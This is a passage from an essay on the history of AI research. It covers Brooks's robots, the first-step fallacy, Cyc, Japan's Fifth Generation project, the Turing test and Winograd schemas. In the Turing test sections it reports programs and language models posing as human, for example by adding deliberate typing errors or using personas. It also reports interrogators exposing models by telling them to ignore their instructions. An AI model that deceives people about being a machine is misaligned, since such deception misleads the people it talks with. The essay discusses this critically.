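
Sutherland's reply to Lighthill had included a reason to build real robots. If a machine takes its input directly from the world, he argued, researchers can no longer rely on the enormous amount of processing that people do before they give a machine its data. In vision, for example, he wrote that nobody had realised how messy images of real objects are, or how much work it takes to interpret them, until researchers tried to use them.

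Rodney Brooks built a research programme at MIT on this idea. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes a hungry person sitting on a chair in a room, with a banana just out of reach. A child who sees a photograph of the scene can suggest standing on the chair. Researchers gave AI planning programs only a few statements using symbols such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANA, including one that a person can stand on a chair. They had already ignored the wallpaper, recognised the chair, and picked out the one fact about chairs that mattered, so the program had only a short search left to do. Brooks called this abstraction "the essence of intelligence and the hard part of the problems being solved", and complained that researchers were doing it themselves.

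Brooks argued that perception can't be neatly separated from reasoning, because what is worth noticing about a chair depends on what one wants to do with it. This was his answer to the defence that planning researchers can write the symbols by hand for now and get them from a camera once vision researchers have finished their part. He also doubted that people's brains use the descriptions people give when they reflect on their own thinking. If he was right, a planning program that needs hand-written symbols may be solving a problem that never arises in that form.

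In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed starting with whole creatures, however simple, that act in the real world. (The title means that an elephant's intelligence deserves study even though it can't play chess.) His robots had no central model of their surroundings because, he wrote, "the world is its own best model". They were built in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. In Allen, an early robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower ones kept running.

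Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from desks in the laboratory. One part of it looked for can-like shapes and drove the robot until its arm lined up with one. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, without any message from the part that drove the robot. A six-legged robot called Genghis scrambled over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. SHRDLU could discuss its actions in English, but it could not have handled a real can.

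The approach worked well for behaviour at about the level of an insect's, and it succeeded commercially. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and sold millions of them. But Brooks had hoped to go much further. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce creatures that move and perceive well, and comparatively little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. This suggested to him that the later abilities were fairly simple once the earlier ones were in place. In 1993 his group began building Cog, a humanoid head, arms and torso meant to develop through contact with people, somewhat as an infant does. Cog could follow moving things with its eyes and reach for them. When the project ended about ten years later, it had come nowhere near a small child's command of language.

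The cognitive scientist David Kirsh had predicted trouble in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, a 1991 reply to Brooks. He accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts, but argued that some kinds of learning and control require concepts or become much easier with them. The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it looks, because how long evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Brooks had put back what the blocks world left out, but he left out language and planning, and he too was counting on the early steps to lead to the later ones.

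### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, called counting on early steps in this way the *first-step fallacy*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his description of it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the start, so even a trivial improvement to a program brings them closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

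The reasoning they objected to goes roughly as follows:

1. A program has done something that takes intelligence when a person does it.
2. Such achievements lie on a single continuum, with general intelligence at the far end.
3. The program has therefore moved the field some way along.
4. More work of the same kind will cover the remaining distance.

The first premise is often true. The argument depends mostly on the second, and the program's success is hardly evidence for it, since the program would have run just as well if no continuum existed. The last step also assumes that nothing along the way will require a different kind of method. Dreyfus thought that common sense would, and the Cyc project later tried to write common sense down by hand.

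A rough calculation shows how much an early success should count. Suppose one gives a method a 20% chance of leading all the way to general intelligence. Suppose also that a method that leads there would solve a given toy problem 95% of the time, and that a dead end would solve it 80% of the time. After a success, the chance that the method leads all the way is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%.

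The success has barely raised the chance that the method has a future, because researchers simplified the problem until most methods could solve it. If methods with no future solved it only 5% of the time, the same success would raise that chance to about 83%. A success is therefore strong evidence only if a method with no future would probably have failed.

The calculation also shows the limits of the objection. The figure went up slightly, so the success was weak evidence for the method and no evidence that the goal is out of reach. The monkey comparison has the same limits. People did land on the moon, though not by climbing trees, and a monkey's failure to climb there did not show that a landing was impossible.

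Dreyfus often went further. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he found signs of stagnation in four areas, which *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists as language translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. He argued that early success was usually followed by unexpected difficulty, and that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

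Seymour Papert, who later supervised Winograd's thesis, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to search a long list, and assumed that it would have to check every item in turn. Papert asked how Dreyfus had measured stagnation, and how much progress it would take to refute him. He also pointed out that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

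These are good objections to the claim that a limit was near, but they give much weaker support to the claim that AI was on its way. Papert explained the appearance of stagnation by comparing AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while their successors worked on specialised problems and might not be able to build an aeroplane. An outsider could mistake that maturity for a standstill. But the aviation engineers of 1968 were improving machines that already flew. AI had no generally intelligent machine to improve, and Dreyfus had questioned precisely whether its specialised problems were the right ones.

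Decades later Stuart Armstrong, with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, compared Dreyfus's 1965 paper with what had happened since. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong called its predictions "astoundingly prescient" for their time. Dreyfus was right that the optimism would fade, and often for the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the role of unconscious processes in recognising objects. His main mistake was to take his predictions to extremes. He had concluded that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run one must think of "non-digital automata". By the time of Armstrong's assessment, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Armstrong wrote that Dreyfus had failed to foresee that researchers would develop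 new methods for the problems he described.

A commenter objected that there was little to learn from a man who always predicted failure, since he would be right whenever progress was slow. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also been right about the reasons, which a habit of predicting failure can't explain. That seems a fair answer for 1965. It is also a reason to trust Dreyfus's diagnosis of particular difficulties more than his forecasts of what would never happen.

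Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, restated the first-step fallacy for the age of deep learning. She cited Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as systems that people had described as steps towards general intelligence. She also discussed a second mistake, the belief that what is easy for people must be easy for machines, and quoted Marvin Minsky: "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The designers of simplified worlds could see that stacking blocks in the right order took thought but not that recognising a block did, which helps explain why they so often left out the hard part.

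Mitchell was writing in mid-2021, and the systems of 2025 and 2026 can do much that she could still describe as far off. Her argument does not depend on those examples, because it concerns what people may infer from a narrow success. She did not say that deep learning had reached its limit. She wrote that people still debated whether more layers and more training data could produce understanding.

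## Cyc and the Fifth Generation project: large programmes built on one diagnosis

SHRDLU worked because Winograd had supplied everything there was to know about a very small world. Programs like it failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes missing knowledge as the natural explanation, but says the remedy was unclear. Some researchers built *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules within a field narrow enough for people to write down everything relevant, while others decided to write down all of common sense.

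That job was too big for a doctoral student and needed an institution. A large programme has to decide early what AI is missing, because it must hire people, build tools and promise its funders something by a certain date. After that, its staff can meet their milestones whether or not the decision was right. Two programmes of the 1980s made opposite decisions. The founder of Cyc, in Texas, thought machines lacked everyday knowledge, while the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project bet mainly on fast logical inference.

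### Lenat's diagnosis

Douglas Lenat made his name in the 1970s with AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. He gave it 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, then ran out of worthwhile things to do. A successor that could also invent new rules of thumb got stuck too. Lenat concluded that people avoid getting stuck because they know a vast amount about the world.

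In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed the limits of large programs on two bottlenecks, which were brittleness in situations the builders had not foreseen and the labour of entering knowledge. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, gives an example of brittleness in a program that diagnoses skin diseases and is useless for anything else, since it lacks even the rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

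Lenat and his colleagues thought that one large stock of knowledge would help programs that got stuck and make new knowledge easier to add. A stuck program could fall back on more general facts or on an analogy from a distant field. For example, it might treat an infection as an invading army and consider containing it. Someone adding an entry for tigers could copy the one for lions and edit it.

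Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why he had rejected the obvious shortcut of letting the program learn by reading. To understand "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", a reader has to know roughly how big boxes, writing pens and animal pens are. A program therefore needs common sense before it can read, so it cannot first get that common sense by reading. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" by having people write about a million axioms by hand. From the mid-1990s, the system would use these axioms to learn the rest through reading and machine learning.

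Lenat knew Cyc was a gamble. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes an account of his early estimates that it would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. Work began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

### Writing down what everyone knows

The team started from encyclopedia articles but cared most about what the articles left out. One example, from John McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, though neither fact is in the text.

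A program can infer both from general rules. In CycL, the logical language that Lenat's team later developed, one of these rules would look roughly like this, with simplified names:

```
(implies
  (reactsTo ?PERSON ?EVENT)
  (awareOf ?PERSON ?EVENT))
```

The terms that start with question marks are variables, so the rule covers any person and any event. The inference then goes as follows:

1. Being saddened is a reaction, so Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death. Putting Wellington and the death in place of the variables gives the conclusion that he was aware of it.
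2. Another rule states that to be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it. Wellington therefore outlived Napoleon.
3. People can't be in two places at once. If the program also has the fact that Wellington was not on St Helena, he can't have witnessed the death, so he must have heard of it.

Lenat and colleagues, still working on the same two short sentences, then asked why anyone would have told him. This led them to rules about fame and rivalry, and then to a tree of human goals, including curiosity and self-importance.

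Most such rules have exceptions. One of Lenat's examples was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is false during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treated most assertions as true by default and filed each under one or more contexts, such as a wedding or total darkness. The team had first assigned each assertion a numerical certainty, but dropped this because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and nobody could keep them consistent. Cyc instead compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

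### A turning point that kept moving

The 1985 plan estimated that a typical one-volume encyclopedia had 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At a paragraph a day, encoding it would take about 150 person-years. At the time, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, only about one new entry would be needed for every ten articles.

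Those were good predictions, because anyone on the project could have checked them. But the team soon turned from the articles themselves to what their readers already knew. This work had no obvious end, and the number of finished articles no longer measured progress. In *CYC-O*, a WIRED interview from the 1990s, the interviewer pointed out that the estimate of how many rules would be enough had grown from one million to two million and then four million. Lenat replied, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," and added that 20 to 40 million more things had to go in over the next decade.

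| Year | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat expected or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | Most of a desk encyclopedia within about ten years |
| 1995 | About 1 million | Reading and machine learning close, with high hopes for the next ten years |
| 2001 | About 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, with the public's help |
| 2016 | 15 to 25 million | The general knowledge essentially done |
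| 2023 | About 30 million | People still checking every new axiom by hand |

*Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years. These figures allow a rough test of whether Cyc reached the predicted turning point, when it would learn by reading. In 1995 Lenat reported about a million axioms from 100 person-years of work, which is 10,000 per person-year, or about 40 per working day. Subtracting that early work leaves 29 million rules from 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. Output per person rose by about half, whereas a system that learned by reading should have raised it many times over. The comparison is imperfect, because later staff also worked for customers and many later rules covered specialised subjects, but a change as large as the one Lenat predicted would probably still show.

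Researchers also reported more direct evidence about Cyc's reading. In 1994 Lenat and a colleague reported that Cyc's grammar component could handle about 75% of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 Cyc researchers described a system for turning English into CycL whose results were correct about half the time. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline. But a system that learned unsupervised at 50% accuracy would soon fill its knowledge base with mistakes.

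### What Cyc delivered

In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for use after 31 years. By then, Cyc had long had paying customers. The Cleveland Clinic had used it to turn doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches, and American government agencies had funded a Cyc database on terrorism. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, stayed profitable.

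The Cleveland work provides some support for Lenat. He said that about 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system, so general knowledge did carry over to a new subject. However, the doctors had to type restricted English and pick the right interpretation from a list, so Cyc was still far from being able to read a medical journal.

Outsiders found it hard to judge anything more ambitious. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it "a magnificent experiment" but had never managed to use it. Liu concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Both points seem right. Because of the secrecy,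 the missing evidence counts less against Cyc, but a company whose machine could teach itself by reading would have had strong reasons to demonstrate it.

Cyc's engineering also raised a problem for the diagnosis. In 1991 Lenat and the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum had proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure, because knowledge is all there is. But the more Cyc contained, the harder it was to find the relevant facts, which is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. The team kept adding specialised inference modules, eventually more than a thousand. Their most general method was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and in 2010 they switched it off for good. Knowledge was clearly not the only thing missing, though Lenat may still have been right that it was needed.

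### Lenat's late defence

In an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Douglas Lenat argued that common sense matters most when something unexpected happens. He said a small set of rules may be fine for 99% of driving, but a driver needs much broader knowledge for the strange remaining 1%. He also valued being able to ask a system "why?" several times in a row and get another reason each time, as one can with a person.

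In Lenat's last paper, published in 2023, he and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements, supply reliable training data and provide a chain of reasoning that people could inspect. The model could suggest new assertions for Cyc and translate English into CycL. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that language models were already often better than Cyc at understanding English. In 1985 Lenat had expected hand-written common sense to make reading possible, but by 2023 he hoped to use language models for reading, which they had learned without his axioms.

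Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Lenat ended his 1995 article by asking how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense, and wrote that "the question will be settled empirically". Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers and say the question still has not been conclusively settled. They want a new, open collection of knowledge that people can examine, because a language model's knowledge is implicit and comes without formal guarantees.

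But Chaudhri and colleagues also list many of Cyc's original uses in which AI has made great progress, including translation, speech understanding and grammar checking. They credit much of this to neural networks, automated agents and *knowledge graphs*, which are databases of facts about particular people, places and things. Lenat's question looks settled for those uses, since people got very far without Cyc. It is still open whether explicit knowledge is worth the effort when somebody has to verify the reasoning, as in tax calculations. If it is, something like Cyc would be useful, but that is a much weaker claim than that AI could not advance without it.

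### Japan's bet on inference

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a ten-year plan and a new institute in Tokyo called ICOT. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. Early plans called for computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and translate, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

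The planners thought one operation lay behind all of this. *Aim of the Project*, the project's summary, identifies "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core function of future computing, and *logic programming* as the way to write software for it. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine searches for a proof. Suppose one rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. When a user asks whether Ann is Carl's grandparent, the machine uses the rule to replace the question with two smaller ones. It then looks for somebody who is both Ann's child and Carl's parent.

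Each successful match of a question to a fact or rule counts as one *logical inference*, and the project measured the speed of its machines in logical inferences per second. ICOT's first machine performed about 30,000 per second. The project's final target was between 100 million and 1 billion, which would require many processors working in parallel. ICOT's final machines used hundreds of processors and reached about 150 million, so the project met its target.

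Engineers commonly measured this speed by having a machine reverse a list of thirty items by a deliberately inefficient method, which takes exactly 496 inferences. At 150 million inferences per second, a machine could reverse the list about 300,000 times a second. This test measures speed fairly but requires no knowledge of language or anything else outside the list.

The extra speed did not bring the promised abilities, for several reasons:

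- Nobody had written rules good enough for a machine to converse or translate well, and faster hardware could not supply them. Lenat would have predicted this.
- Because of the combinatorial explosion, even a machine 5,000 times as fast could typically search only a few steps further ahead.
- Searching for proofs on many processors at once was difficult to organise. ICOT's parallel language therefore had the machine commit to one applicable rule and discard the alternatives. Programmers who wanted a search had to write it themselves, which gave up much of the original appeal of logic programming.
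- Ordinary workstations improved quickly, so few customers had a reason to buy special inference machines.

### The case for the Fifth Generation

Observers could see the gap between the project's milestones and its ambitions well before it ended. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported computer specialists' view that the project had "veered off" from AI to take the lead in parallel processing and logic programming. But experts at Argonne National Laboratory were impressed, and one of them, Ewing Lusk, thought the Japanese were "pretty much on track". These judgements are compatible because the project could be on track for its technical goals without getting closer to a computer that could hold a conversation.

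By then, the project's description of its goals included little about conversation. *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results* (Kurozumi, 1991) gave the objective as new technology, especially for parallel processing and inference, that would support "knowledge information processing". The project did well by that standard. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its "enormous gains" from parallelism. One of ICOT's theorem-proving programs settled some open questions in algebra.

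Defenders also point to the project's benefits for researchers. Computer companies lent ICOT young engineers, who returned to their companies with experience of advanced research, and ICOT's conferences connected Japanese computer scientists with colleagues abroad. ICOT released its software free of charge when the project ended.

These benefits were real and may have justified much of the money. However, they are little evidence that AI needed fast inference, because a well-run project on almost any hard computing problem would have trained engineers and built a community. Parallel computing did later become essential to AI, but mostly for the arithmetic inside neural networks.

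### Tests the projects could have run

Both projects measured what their staff could directly increase. The Fifth Generation project counted inferences per second. Cyc's most quoted figure was its number of assertions, though Lenat called the exact count "a red herring". Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations and one general rule that different occupations rarely overlap. Lenat's staff could have added another million assertions by replacing that rule with specific ones, such as that doctors are rarely plumbers, without improving the system.

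ICOT could have tested its diagnosis with little effort, because a slow machine given more time can do the work of a fast one. The first machine needed about three and a half days to do what the final machines did in one minute. Once it was running, in the mid-1980s, researchers could have given a translation program several days per passage and checked whether the translations improved. Limited memory would have ruled out some programs, but poor results from the rest would have been a warning. The end of the project's first stage would have been a natural time to act on it. The timeline in KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* lists three stages and ends the first in 1984.

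In 1985, the Cyc project could have tested its diagnosis by having a person stand in for the finished knowledge base. A reading program would have stopped whenever it needed a fact about the world, and the person would have supplied it. If the program still misunderstood ordinary text, or could not work out what to ask, that would have shown that it lacked more than common-sense knowledge. The test would have taken perhaps a few person-years of work.

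Lenat and colleagues had thought about failure more than most. For each of its eight goals, their plan gave a measure of progress and said what they would do if they failed. But the failures they thought might end the project were failures to enter knowledge. If they could not represent an example of each of the roughly 400 kinds of encyclopedia article within a few years, they would rethink everything.

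The Cyc team's best test of the diagnosis was its eighth goal, which was to connect Cyc to other AI programs and measure whether those programs improved. If they did not, the team might "have to wait" until Cyc approached its final size, because Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". The estimate of that final size kept growing, so a disappointing result could always mean that Cyc needed more rules.

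Funding also affected how long each project could continue. The Fifth Generation project had a fixed term and closed in March 1993 after a one-year extension. Cyc had a similar deadline in the mid-1990s, when reading was due to replace hand-coding as its main source of knowledge, but Cycorp then found customers who paid for working databases. Nobody therefore had to decide whether Cyc was any closer to learning on its own. In 2005 Lenat estimated that perhaps half of the company's funding moved it in the direction it needed to go.

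Persisting through bad decades isn't always a mistake. Neural network researchers persisted too, and for much of that time their prospects looked no better than Lenat's. But in the 1990s their networks read cheques, a task that outsiders had set and could verify. Cyc also had outside customers, but its developers never published a comparable result for common sense or for learning by reading.

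## The Turing test and Winograd schemas: tests passed by other means

Outsiders found it hard to judge Cyc partly because there was no agreed test of common sense. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed one that anybody could mark. It used short sentences, each with an ambiguous pronoun that people interpret correctly without noticing the ambiguity. Levesque thought a program would need common sense to interpret the pronouns correctly. Nine years later programs scored nearly as well as people, and two researchers who had helped him build the test concluded that it had not measured common sense.

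Levesque meant his test to improve on a much older one, which depends on a similar assumption.

### The imitation game and the Loebner Prize

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and must tell which is which. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, explains the reasoning behind the test. People's conversation shows that they are intelligent, so a machine that passes by conversing indistinguishably from a person must be intelligent too, though an intelligent machine might still fail.

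Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. People often treat this as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a forecast and not part of the criterion. Turing may not have intended a formal test. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* notes that he was always careful to call it a game.

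On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum hosted what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Programs competed for an annual prize founded by Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment. The best program that year would receive $1,500, and Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test.

The organisers knew that no program could pass the unrestricted test, so they made it easier. Every player, human or machine, had one declared topic. The judges had to stick to that topic and talk as they would to a stranger, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computers. Each ranked the players from least to most human, then drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

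Equipment failures reduced the human players from four to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven. On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. But five of the ten judges thought the winning program was human, and in all, judges mistook a program for a human in eight of 60 judgements. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, one of the two humans, for a machine, including one who thought no human would know as much about Shakespeare as she did.

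The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic. It often repeated the judges' own sentences with the pronouns swapped, a trick from the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Sometimes it swapped them wrongly or produced nonsense, but a judge could mistake nonsense for whimsy. Shieber, a referee at the contest, called this strategy "PARRY's finesse". PARRY was an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its conversations could not tell it from real patients, who also change the subject and ignore questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the result by proposing to simulate a patient who never responds, using a typewriter that wasn't connected to a computer.

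After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules prohibited, to see whether the program repeated it later.

Shieber did not think better rules would solve the problem. He compared the contest with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which was set up in 1959 and won in 1977. That prize worked because it had a clear purpose and the task was just beyond existing technology. He then imagined a flying contest in 1492, with an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight. Someone wins the first year with springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so the other contestants build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the organisers announce that there has been little progress in flight.

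The director of the Loebner contest said that the programs showed little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber replied that the progress was in basic research, which would not show up as slightly better conversation each year. He concluded that any contest judged on behaviour would either be too difficult for anyone to win or reward things that did not matter. He suggested that experts instead choose promising work to reward, as the Nobel committees do.

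According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), Loebner defended his contest as a way to measure the state of the art. But the contest could miss progress made elsewhere, as Shieber's story shows. The tricks also continued after the organisers dropped the topic limit, which *Human-Computer Conversation* reports they had done by the late 1990s. The same source reports that the 1998 winning program had the persona of a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, so judges could hardly expect it to be well informed.

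### An artificial con artist

In 1995, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, by the AI researchers Hayes and Ford, argued that imitating people was the wrong goal even for a properly run test. It described the game as a badly designed experiment because a machine passes when the interrogator can't tell it from a person. That could mean either that the machine is very good or that the interrogator asked poor questions. Deciding which requires knowing what questions would reveal intelligence, and the game was supposed to make that unnecessary. The game also gives no credit for partial success, since a machine that sounds wrong in a tenth of its replies will almost always lose.

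Hayes and Ford also objected that the game rewards deception. A machine that is fast at arithmetic has to pretend to be slow, and one Loebner winner made deliberate typing errors, then backspaced to correct them at human speed. They said that such a contest would produce "an artificial con artist", and that many of the most useful programs are useful because they are unlike people. They compared imitating people to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Copying birds made sense while nobody knew how flight worked, but progress came once engineers treated lift, power and control as separate problems and solved them by any means available.

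Their argument has held up better than some of their forecasts. They suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers, and wrote that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless". Many millions of people now use programs that converse fluently. But these programs don't normally try to pass as human, and recent experiments suggest they would do badly at it without special instructions.

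### Language models take the test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known of these experiments. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The system won if the interrogator picked it, so random guessing would give it a win rate of 50%. The interrogators, who were students at the University of California San Diego and paid online participants, played 1,023 games in total.

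Some of the systems were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others were told little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human.

| System | Instructions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
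| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

Longer conversations made little difference. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that in 396 fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 with a persona won 59%, Llama won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

GPT-4.5 with its persona did far better than Turing's forecast required, though a quarter of a century late. Interrogators identified it correctly only 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time they took it for the human, which is too often for it to be strictly indistinguishable from a person. They could detect some difference but misinterpreted it, so an interrogator who knew the pattern could reverse every verdict and usually be right.

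The bottom rows of the table are the best evidence that the score does not measure intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA had about the same win rate, although only GPT-4o can write working software and summarise a contract. A few sentences telling GPT-4.5 what personality to adopt doubled its win rate without giving it any new knowledge or reasoning ability. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

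The interrogators mostly didn't test for intelligence either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random keys, or told the system to ignore its instructions. Weintraub had recommended much the same thing in 1991.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up far less of its training text than English does. Their games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own instructions for playing a person. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on language did especially badly, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

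This result illustrates the objection by Hayes and Ford to experiments that look for no difference. With only 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 34% to 69%. Segersven and Henttonen use the game to see whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social group, not to test intelligence. In an earlier version with rock climbers, a language model's answers had the right facts and slang but were unconvincing about fear.

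### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque wanted a test that was easy to mark and did not reward deception. He took the idea from an example by Terry Winograd, the author of SHRDLU. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences like this, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. The standard example is:

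- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **large**.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**.

The trophy is too large, or the suitcase is too small. A person explaining the answer would say that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller. Lenat's sentences about the box and the pen relied on the same kind of knowledge.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the pairs keep a program from scoring well by shallow rules. The examiners choose one sentence of each pair at random and ask which of two possible answers the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the nearest noun before the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" to both versions, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large", so it has exactly a 50% chance of being right. The same is true of any rule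 that ignores the changed word, because it gives both sentences the same answer, which is right for only one of them.

Pairing the sentences does not stop a program from using simple rules about the changed word to choose an answer. Levesque therefore excluded sentences like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. He also excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Schemas that met all these conditions and still sounded natural were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour.

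Some schemas that can be solved by word association still made it into the test. In one, a tree falls through a roof in a storm and "it" has to be "repaired" or "removed". A program can match "repaired" to the roof because people usually repair roofs. Kocijan and colleagues cite a count of 37 such sentences in the standard set of 273. A program that got all of these right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so these flaws alone can't explain later scores. Subtler associations that a person reading the sentences would miss may explain more.

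### From guessing to 90%

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The best of six programs in the only formal contest scores 58% |
| 2018 | Programs based on the language model BERT do no better than always giving the commonest answer, on a reworded version |
| May 2019 | 72.5% on the standard set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% on the reworded version |
| November 2019 | 90.1% on the standard set |

In one study people scored about 92% on schemas from the standard set, so by the end of 2019 programs had almost caught up.

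Most of the programs in the 2016 contest used hand-written knowledge. Their developers had supplied only what the published examples required, and the programs did no better than chance on new ones. Another system solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences into its formal language and supplied the relevant background facts, but fewer than half when software did that part. This suggests that the difficulty lay less in the reasoning than in this preparation, which is the work Brooks said planning researchers were doing for their programs.

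The successful programs of 2019 avoided that step. In outline, the method that reached 72.5% works like this:

1. Replace the pronoun with a blank, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because ___ is too large."
2. Have a language model estimate how likely "the trophy" and "the suitcase" are to fill the blank.
3. Answer with the likelier one.

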